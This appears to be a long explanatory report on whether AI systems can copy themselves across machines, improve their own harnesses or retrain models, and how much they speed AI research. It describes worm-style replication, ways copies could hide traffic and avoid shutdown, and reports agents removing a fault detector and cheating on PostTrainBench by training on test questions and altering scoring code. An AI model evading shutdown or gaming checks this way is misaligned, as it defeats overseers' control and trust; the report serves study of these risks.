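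The results probably understate what AI systems can do now. The newest models in the test came out in December 2025, and Luo and colleagues traced 46% of the failures to limits in the tools they had provided. Another 42% came from models using the tools badly. But the test ended when the agent could run commands on the server. The agent did not have to transfer a model or attack a second machine, so the test covers only the first half of Palisade's sequence.

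None of these three studies included active defenders. Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection, and the machines in the Toronto network had no antivirus software or active firewall. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) did include defenses on the machines under attack. Leading AI systems completed some realistic attacks and could change their methods to get past the defenses. But they also triggered warnings, their results varied greatly from run to run, and they had trouble with long sequences of actions after the break-in. *AgentCyberRange* calls them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Self-replication requires such a sequence, including a transfer of many gigabytes that an owner monitoring the machine could notice.

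The planted flaws also made targets unrealistically common. Every machine in the Toronto network was vulnerable and could be reached from every other machine. In a real company, a worm would spend much of its time examining machines it could not enter. A worm that carries its own model must also find graphics processors, and Air and colleagues think the shortage of reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable ones is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Smaller models would ease this shortage. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate end to end in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

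Palisade has published a simulator that extrapolates its results to the wider world. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the simulator assumes agents could hack and spread as effectively there as they did in the tests. The studies of harder targets give reason to doubt that assumption. Palisade's chain reaches the second level of the maturity scale, which requires completing the whole sequence in an easy test. The Toronto worm faced a more varied network but doesn't reach the third level, because its targets were undefended and its main runs used the researchers' hardware.

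### Where the goal came from

People gave the agents their goal in all of these experiments, so the results measure whether the agents can spread, not how likely they are to try on their own. In Palisade's four-country chain, each copy received the original prompt along with the weights. Without the prompt, the new model could have answered requests but would have had no instruction to attack the next machine. Guan and colleagues also built their harness for spreading. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals automating known hacking techniques than about an AI system getting out of control on its own.

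## Could a self-copying AI system keep going outside a laboratory?

The copies in the Palisade and Toronto experiments ran on machines that researchers had prepared, and nobody tried to remove them. Outside a laboratory, a self-copying AI system would need to find machines that can run its model and make new copies faster than people shut the old ones down. These needs conflict because computers with powerful graphics processors are expensive, which gives their owners reason to watch what runs on them. Cheap household devices often go unwatched, but they run a capable model very slowly.

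### What a lasting population would need

In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI system's ability to get resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar problems. They warned that once a system can do these things, it may become much harder to say what else it could do. The agents they built from the models of the time completed only the easiest test tasks.

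Their team later became METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR described how an uncontrolled population of agents might grow. It could start with stolen weights, an open-weight model or a model that copied itself off its developer's servers. The agents would then need income, hardware and a way to avoid shutdown.

METR's example of how agents could make money was email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and asks for a payment. With 5% of that market, the agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The machine that ran Palisade's largest Qwen copy costs $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year, so $100 million would pay for roughly 1,400 to 2,300 such machines for a year. Agents have no legal identity, which would make it harder to buy processors in bulk, but METR did not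 think this would stop them. To avoid shutdown, they could spread over many small clusters and hide them with existing anonymity tools. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

METR's analysis assumes very competent agents, which would have to take business from experienced criminals while banks and police responded. No model in the April 2025 RepliBench tests could pass even a simple identity check. The analysis shows that a lasting population of such agents is conceivable, but it does not measure how close any system is to creating one.

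### Running a model on television boxes

A replicator that runs on other people's cheap devices needs much less money. On October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic released a study of this possibility, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion weights, on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that had 4 gigabytes of memory and cost about $55 each. The model was too large for any single box, so each weight was stored in fewer bits, a technique called quantization, and the model was split across the boxes. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 300-word answer, or about 400 tokens, takes 17 minutes.

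Another experiment tested whether a small model can set up inference on unfamiliar hardware. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B got another small model, Llama3.1-8B, running on eight of nine types of device, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). This ability would let an AI-driven worm target more kinds of device than a conventional worm could. When the agent could use notes from earlier attempts, its success rate at setting up inference rose from about 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference.

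The last test, described in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), combined the steps on a simulated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to each one and start a working model there. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Because there were only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 28% to over 99%.

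### Which models succeeded, and what they copied

No small model finished the network test, although headlines about the study referred to small models. Zhou and Freeman write that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can complete the simplified sequence, while models with 30 billion weights or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Nolan's report that only GLM-5.2 succeeded is consistent with this because it covers only the open-weight models. The figure of eight out of nine device types is for a small model, but it covers only one step.

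A weight-based replicator, which runs its own weights on each new device, is also easy to confuse with one that copies only its harness. The network test was closer to harness-only copying. GLM-5.2 made the decisions, but it installed Llama3.1-8B, which had not been shown to be capable of making the next copy. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments do not show self-replication, and they are right in the strict sense of the term.

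Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread and that the target machines required no login. The orders matter little here, because the test measured whether the agents could spread, not whether they would try to without being told. The missing login matters more. The researchers had left open the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets developers run commands on a device, so the worm did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman treat their results as an upper bound for this reason, and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

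Some real devices also have this weakness. By early 2026, criminals had hijacked about two million devices into a network called the Kimwolf botnet, and many of these were cheap Android TV boxes with the same debugging tool exposed. Breaking in was therefore easier in the test than it would be on most machines, but perhaps not much easier than on the least secure ones.

Palisade's four-country chain used Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion weights, but its targets were servers with large graphics processors. This may explain the apparent conflict with the finding about small models, which may struggle more with unfamiliar, limited hardware than with completing a copying sequence.

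### What weak hardware costs

If a replicator captured two million TV boxes like Anthropic's, it could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, each on a group of 15 boxes. Together, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. If one H100, a data center processor, produces 1,300 tokens a second from the same model by serving many requests at once, 40 H100s would match the botnet. Renting them at the prices Palisade paid would cost $100 to $160 an hour.

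A criminal who only wanted computing power would do better to rent it. The advantage of the boxes is that no company can switch them all off, but their computing power is divided among thousands of slow copies, each of which would still need 17 minutes to write 300 words.

Groups of devices are fragile too. If each box has a 95% chance of staying connected for a day, there is only a 46% chance that all 15 will. A replicator could keep spare boxes with duplicate pieces of the model, but it would have to capture more devices for every working copy.

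A smaller model can run on a single device instead of a group. On October 20, 2026, a week after Anthropic's study appeared, Saxton installed a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion weights on a cheap single-board computer that was already running part of a house. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, 33 times as fast as the model on the TV boxes. The computer continued its normal work and did not overheat, so an owner might not notice such a model. But the model passed only six of eight simple checks. Told to control three listed devices and refuse all other requests, it issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. The next larger version needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory, more than the 3 gigabytes the computer had free.

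The model that fit easily on the device was not reliable enough to follow a list of three items, let alone break into other machines. This illustrates the trade-off between size and reliability, but six prompts on one board cannot establish what small models can do in general.

Weak devices could instead send their requests to captured machines with graphics processors, as the cleverhans overview of the Toronto worm describes. Copies on household devices would then run much faster, but they would depend on a smaller number of powerful machines, and defenders who found those machines could disable many copies at once.

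### How long one copy takes

The time needed to send a model over a network is its size divided by the connection speed. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight it takes up about 54 gigabytes, or 432 billion bits. At 20 megabits a second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection, the transfer takes about six hours.

| Model file | Size | At 20 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
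|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, quantized (Saxton) | 0.77 GB | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| A model with 27 billion weights at 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| The same model at 16 bits each | 54 GB | 6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as Palisade's agents copied it | 119 GB | 13 hours | 16 minutes |

On weak hardware, the transfer takes less time than the rest of the job. The agent also has to examine the new device, install software and correct its own mistakes, and it generates tokens slowly. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing a device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B. At 0.39 tokens a second, 71 to 150 hours is only enough time to write 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. By contrast, The Decoder reports that each successful hop in Palisade's chain took about 50 minutes on average.

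Copying also leaves traces. An expert interviewed by Live Science said that moving such large files creates suspicious traffic. Red Code recommends watching for large model transfers, unexpected connections between devices, unusual use of the debugging tool and inference that runs for hours on consumer hardware. A company with a security team could notice these signs, but most households have nobody looking for them, so detection would fall largely to internet providers and device makers. A replicator could make its traffic less noticeable by having each new device download the weights from a public site, as ordinary users do. The site could then help stop the replicator by blocking the download or recording which devices requested it.

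### When a population grows and when it dies out

A slow replicator's survival depends on how fast defenders remove its copies. Let b be the number of new copies each copy makes per day and d the fraction of copies that defenders remove per day. Starting from N₀ copies, the expected number after t days is N₀e^((b − d)t). The population doubles every 0.69/(b − d) days if b is larger than d and shrinks if b is smaller.

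A fairly small change in how fast defenders remove copies can decide whether the population grows or shrinks. If b = 0.5, each copy makes a new one every two days on average, which is close to the slower end of Anthropic's estimate for Qwen3.5-9B. At a removal rate of 0.4 a day, the population grows at a rate of 0.1 a day, doubles about every week, and would take about 20 weeks to go from one copy to a million. At a removal rate of 0.6 a day, it halves about every week, so 1,000 copies fall to about one after ten weeks.

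The population shrinks unless the average copy lasts long enough to make a replacement. At a removal rate of 0.4 a day, copies last two and a half days on average. That would be enough for a replicator that needs two days per copy, but not for one built on Gemma4-26B-A4B, which needs at least three days.

Even if a self-copying system's population grows on average, it can die out by chance while there are few copies. If each copy independently makes new copies at a constant rate b and is lost at a constant rate d, a population that starts from one copy has a d/b chance of extinction. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.4, that chance is 80%. Starting with ten copies reduces it to 0.8^10, or 11%. Many copies released deliberately would therefore be much more likely to persist than a single escaped agent.

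Growth also slows as suitable devices run out. Once the replicator holds a fifth of them, only four-fifths of its attempts find a free device, and b falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The population then levels off, provided the replicator can recapture cleaned devices. If owners also fix the flaw when they remove a copy, the supply of targets shrinks and the population eventually declines.

Neither rate would stay constant in practice. Defenders might find a feature common to every copy and block most of them at once. The replicator might move to a new type of device or, judging by the notes in Anthropic's test, become better at installing itself. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days and think such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to attack. Growth that slow would still give defenders time to respond if somebody noticed the infection early.

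### Copying the prompt and the memory

An agent that gets its inference from a provider has almost no data to move. For example, anyone can download the harness for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another contain its instructions, personality and notes, and come to about 50 kilobytes. That is roughly a millionth of the size of the 54-gigabyte model, and would take a fiftieth of a second to send at 20 megabits a second. To make a copy, the agent has to set up a server, install the harness, upload the files and start the program.

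One argument made after OpenClaw's success is that agents will spread this way before they can spread by moving weights, because the technical work is easier and the copy can use a leading commercial model instead of whatever fits on a captured device. Copies would differ from one another because each can edit its own files. Edits that helped an agent survive or spread would become more common, even if no person or agent intended this. Over time, the surviving agents might become better at copying themselves and more inclined to do so. The abilities of the underlying model would still limit how far these changes could go.

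The main weakness of this route is that the agent depends on a provider. A provider that recognizes the agent can close its account, and only a few providers offer models that are good enough at long tasks. Providers may find it difficult to recognize the agent, since they process trillions of tokens a day and its requests could resemble those of any other customer. If one provider blocked the agent, it could switch to another or to an open-weight model hosted elsewhere, though it would probably lose some ability.

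The agent must also pay for inference and hosting. If these cost $10 a day per copy, 1,000 copies would need $10,000 a day from work, fraud or stolen accounts. Free hosting could lower the bill, but sign-up checks designed to stop bots still block many agents. A population that can copy itself in minutes can therefore still run out of money in a day and stop growing.

An agent that rents its inference would probably do less damage than a capable model that holds its own weights. The damage would consist of scams, spam and stolen computing power, much like that from computer viruses and online crime. The distinction will matter less as open-weight models improve, because the agent could later install a model of its own.

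### How far away do experts think lasting replication is?

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, said in May 2026 that "we're rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI system, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, replied that many of the test environments were "like soft jelly" and that a company with even moderate monitoring would be a harder target. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes both.

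O'Reilly's objection is strong for servers that could run a capable model at a useful speed, since companies own most of them. It is weaker for household devices, which have little monitoring, but a replicator on those devices faces the hardware limits that Anthropic measured. Ladish's prediction requires an AI system to overcome one of these obstacles, and no published experiment has shown a system doing so while people tried to stop it.

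Criminals with AI agents may be the more immediate danger, as the experts in Live Science argued, because a criminal can supply most of what a self-copying system lacks. Criminals can pass identity checks, pay for servers, choose vulnerable targets and restart the program after defenders remove it. They also do not need it to last, since a worm that spreads for three days can steal enough data to be worth the effort. Fixing flaws and closing debugging ports help protect a device whether or not a person is directing the attack.

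The published judgments differ in what they cover, and only one gives a date.

| Date | Who | Judgment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kinniment and colleagues | Could not rule out that the next generation of models would be capable | Getting resources, copying and adapting |
| November 2024 | METR | No decisive barrier; no date | A large population that earns money and hides |
| December 2025 | AI Security Institute | Unlikely to succeed under real conditions at present | Completing several steps in sequence without detection |
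| May 2026 | Ladish (Palisade) | "Rapidly approaching"; no date | Copies on thousands of computers that nobody can shut down |
| October 2026 | Zhou and Freeman (Anthropic) | Small models match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026; small weight-based replicators possible "soon after" | A simplified test first, then replication on cheap devices |

The UK AI Security Institute drew on tests from the third quarter of 2025. Later models have gone further in easy tests, as Palisade's chain shows, but those tests left out the conditions behind the institute's doubts about whether a system could stay undetected and keep its access.

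Zhou and Freeman got their date by measuring how quickly small open-weight models have improved and assuming that the pace would continue. A small model could reach GLM-5.2's general level on schedule and still fail the network test, for instance because it loses track of a long task. Passing would show that a model small enough for cheap hardware can complete the sequence on machines with no login. For the "soon after" to be right, agents would then soon have to be able to break into protected devices, run their own weights on them and replace copies faster than people remove them. No one in the table, including Zhou and Freeman, gives a date for replication that lasts for months against active opposition.

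## Can an AI system rewrite its own code or retrain itself?

A copy of an AI system is only as capable as the original. To become more capable, the system has to change itself or how its successors are made. It could improve its harness to make fuller use of its existing model, improve training software and chips to make the next model quicker or cheaper to produce, or change its weights to alter what the model itself can do.

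AI agents can rewrite their own harnesses, and in some tests this has more than doubled their scores. They have also sped up software that trains leading models. They can train small models, though usually not as well as the companies that built those models. But in July 2026 no AI system could create a complete, improved copy of itself, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in the German magazine Der Spiegel.

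### An agent that edits its own harness

More than 20 years ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for today's AI systems, because the value of a new tool depends on how the model happens to use it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test of how well an agent performs on a set of programming tasks after it changes its own code.

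They started with a deliberately simple agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a command line and a file editor. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. **Keep an archive.** The system stores every working agent produced so far, including mediocre ones.
2. **Choose a parent.** It picks an agent from the archive partly at random, favoring those that score well and those with few working offspring.
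3. **Let the parent edit its own code.** The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes one new feature and programs it.
4. **Test the child.** The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and in the main experiment the most promising agents attempt 200 in total.
5. **Keep the child.** It joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

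The main experiment used SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in existing Python projects. After about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents built themselves an editor that could change part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one.

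Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, so improved agents never worked on their successors. Its gains tapered off quickly, which is evidence that the better agents in the full version were also better at improving agents. A version without the archive also did worse, because one bad edit made later improvements harder. The best agent in the full SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, which a system that kept only its latest success would have discarded.

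The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the same tasks were used to pick the best agent and to grade it. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, the score rose by 24 points, from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark it rose by 16.5 points, about a third less. But most of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. Its harness also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the improved one.

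The agents could change only their harness. People fixed the model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents. The system completed the whole sequence of editing, testing and editing again without a person choosing the edits. Self-modification of the harness, on its own, therefore reaches the second level of maturity, which is completing a whole sequence in an easy test.

### The agent that removed the detector

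In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had not used during long tasks. To detect this, the researchers had the harness add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. Each agent received a score from 0 to 2.

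One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits in its lineage, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector therefore found nothing, although the fault remained. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see that code.

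Cheating is more harmful in this kind of loop than in a single test. High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, so an agent that cheats successfully will tend to have more offspring, which inherit its altered code.

### Successors that also edit the method of improvement

Later systems have scored higher, but they use different models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from self-editing. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine at 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues let agents learn from several attempts at once, including those of agents from other lines of descent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists that system at 78.3% on the 60 tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot.

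With only 60 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 78.3% result runs from about 66% to 87%. Liu and colleagues also used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the difference would probably have appeared without self-editing.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made a more important change by combining the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program and letting the agent edit both. The original Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, since both involve programming. That assumption fails for other tasks. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its own code. Even in programming, the original agent followed a fixed procedure written by people to look for its next improvement.

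Their system matched the original's gains on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots. It built itself a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked. The researchers then had agents developed on the paper-review and robotics tasks improve an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred agents were good at improving it, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements rather than the part that solves tasks.

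This experiment comes closest of these to strong recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving, because its skill at making improvements carried over to a task it had not practiced. But the model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

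### Faster training software and chips

An agent can also improve the tools that produce its successors. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that does this. A person first supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. Google's Gemini models then write variations on the code, and the evaluator automatically runs and scores each one. The system stores the best in a database and draws examples from it for the next round.

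In one case, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work in a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini. This made the routine 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it sped up the training of later versions of the models it runs on.

AlphaEvolve saved only 1% of training time because the routine it sped up took up only about 5% of that time. If a routine takes up a fraction f of training time and becomes s times as fast, training time falls by f × (1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, f is about 5%, so even making the routine instantaneous would have saved only about 5%. Large savings would require improvements to many parts of the process, and each part would need its own evaluator.

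Google DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Another program found by AlphaEvolve sped up a common operation in AI models by up to 32.5%. It also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip, and the new circuit had to pass checks that it still calculated correctly. The company said that speeding up training routines had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments.

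By May 2026 Google was regularly using the system to design its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a far larger gain than the 1% for Gemini, possibly because Google's engineers had already optimized their training code thoroughly.

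These programs are in ordinary commercial use, as few results on self-improvement are. But speeding up code, which Anthropic also tests in its models, is only one step in building a successor. AlphaEvolve's faster routine made Gemini cheaper to train but did not make Gemini better at designing routines. People also chose the problems and supplied the evaluators. Training software therefore remains at the first level of maturity (separate steps).

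Google has since given agents a larger role. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said that agents controlled part of the computing power used to develop new Gemini models and ran experiments with it, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. He credited self-improvement with some of Gemini's recent gains but said the lab was still far from running the whole cycle without people. Google did not disclose how much of the computing power the agents controlled or how much of the gains came from their work.

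### Training another model's weights

By 2017, programs could already change their own weights without human examples, reaching superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves and learning from the games. But people had designed the learning method, and it never changed. Deciding how a model should learn is a harder task.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this for post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. An agent receives a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 processor. It gets no starting code or training data, and it may not train on the test questions, alter the test or submit a different model. The four base models have up to about 4 billion weights, and the seven benchmarks cover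 mathematics, science, programming, the use of software functions, creative writing and health advice.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It chose about 203,000 training examples, but the training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. Claude then cut the set to 20,000 examples, finished training, fixed a missing configuration file and used the remaining time for another round. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the Claude usage cost $4.62.

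Results across all tasks were lower than those of the companies' own post-trained versions. The averages in the table give more weight to harder benchmarks. Version 1.1 is a later edition of the test, so its scores are only roughly comparable with earlier ones.

| What was tested | Score | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5% | Original |
| Base models shown a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% | Original |
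| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% | Original |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% | Original |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 23.2% | Original |
| The companies' own post-trained versions | 51.1% | Original |
| Trained by GPT-5.5 | 27.8% | 1.1 |
| Trained by GLM-5.2 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Trained by RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B | 30.0% | 1.1 |
| Trained by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4% | 1.1 |

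The second row makes the agents' gains less impressive. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt can fix that without training. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going further would probably require better methods, such as learning from a stronger model or by trial and error. Nearly all the agents relied on the simplest method, training on examples of good answers.

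Agents did beat the companies on a few narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was trying to make a model that was good at many things, while the agent had to improve only one score.

### A model trained to train models

The scores in the last four rows come from *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), for which Gao, Yu and colleagues tested eight models in November 2026. The eight did not include the leading companies' newest models, so the best current score is probably higher. Gao and colleagues also used an easier version of the test, taken from the report that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6. This version leaves out some of the hardest benchmarks and measures how much of the gap between the base model and the company's version an agent closes.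 DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash closed 63% of the gap on average.

The researchers mainly wanted to make a model better at training other models. They built 281 practice tasks from research papers and an existing set of tests, had leading models attempt them, and kept 324 successful sessions. They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on those sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30%, slightly above GPT-5.5's score.

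The discarded sessions show what agents still do badly. In some, the agent trained a model without setting the marker that tells it to stop writing, so the model's answers never ended. In others, the agent tried one training method after another without looking at the questions the model got wrong, or failed to submit the finished model in the required form. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoTrainess* that post-training takes more than programming, because over many hours an agent must also plan, prepare data, keep long training jobs running and remember the results of earlier experiments.

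Retraining remains at the first level of maturity. At the second level, agents train a model that is better than they are at training the next one. RSI-Dojo comes close to this, but people designed the project and ran the training, and the skill came from the records of other models. The agents in PostTrainBench trained models far smaller than themselves, and nobody tested whether those models could train others.

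### Cheating at PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues used a language model to check runs for cheating, and gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score. In one part of the study, it flagged 23 cases of training on forbidden test material, across five agents. One agent, built on MiniMax M2.5, loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorize them.

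Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts, an agent built on Kimi K2.5 submitted the company's finished model as its own work. In an earlier version of the test, an agent altered the scoring software.

Some of these violations may not have been deliberate. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate training data, but it used the service for that purpose hours later. By then the rule had probably dropped out of the text still available to the model.

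Rank and colleagues' results only weakly support their suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, while the much weaker Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both cheated.

The essay *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* puts the chance of this at under 10%. It treats the cheating as a reason for doubt, because an agent that raises its score by corrupting the research has not improved anything. This objection does little to weaken the published scores, since detected cheating lowered them. It applies more strongly to a loop that runs without people, where some cheating would go undetected.

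### Why gains level off within a run

In several of these experiments, performance improved quickly at first and then slowed. On PostTrainBench, agents reached 10–12% after one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run.

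One reason the gains shrink is that the model stays fixed. Changes to the harness can remove obstacles, such as a clumsy file editor, but after the worst are fixed, the model's own ability limits the score. In a hypothetical example, the model limits the score to 60%, the agent starts at 20%, and each edit closes 5% of the remaining gap. After n edits the score is 60 − 40 × 0.95^n, so the first 20 edits add about 26 points and the next 20 add only about 9. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a similar limit. Replacing its model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the improved agent's score from 50% to 59.5% without further edits.

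Progress from one model generation to the next has been faster. The best PostTrainBench score by a Claude model rose from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, but that required Anthropic to produce new models. *HELIX* (2026) proposes changing the harness and the model together, which would make progress less dependent on the developer producing new models.

A fixed test also slows progress because it becomes less informative as the remaining improvements get smaller. On a sample of 60 tasks, an agent that can solve half of all such tasks will score below 44% or above 56% about a third of the time. The test will therefore often miss an edit that makes the agent two points better, and the system may instead build on an agent that scored well by chance. AlphaEvolve has an advantage because program speed is easy to measure precisely.

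A third limit is that agents can cheat on tests, so their scores may keep rising after real improvement has stopped. People can hide the scoring code or check results separately, as Google did with its chip circuit, but checking whether a new model is better in general is much harder. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that verification is "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. Yang argues that the loop may stop after the first round if an AI system cannot tell whether its new version is better.

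## How much of AI research do AI systems do, and how much faster does it go?

Developing a leading AI model involves writing code, running experiments, choosing what to try and judging the results. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the company's code and could run some well-defined experiments better than skilled people. People still chose most of the goals and decided which results to trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the speedup, but Anthropic kept much of the evidence confidential.

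Much of the detail on how AI research is divided between people and AI systems comes from Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic was measuring its own product, Claude, and in several cases used Claude as the judge.

### Writing code

Before Anthropic released the programming agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code the company added to its codebase. By May 2026, its share had passed 80%. Anthropic probably undercounts Claude's share, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other software generated automatically. But this share doesn't measure how much of the work Claude does, since an engineer can describe a fault in two sentences and then spend an hour checking Claude's fix without writing any of the code.

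The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A July 2026 note from METR gives two possible reasons. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. Agents also produce a lot of low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, which might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to the job, so they did not save it four years of work.

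Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. However, according to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects outside the company would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. METR published that result in March 2026, so it does not cover the newest models.

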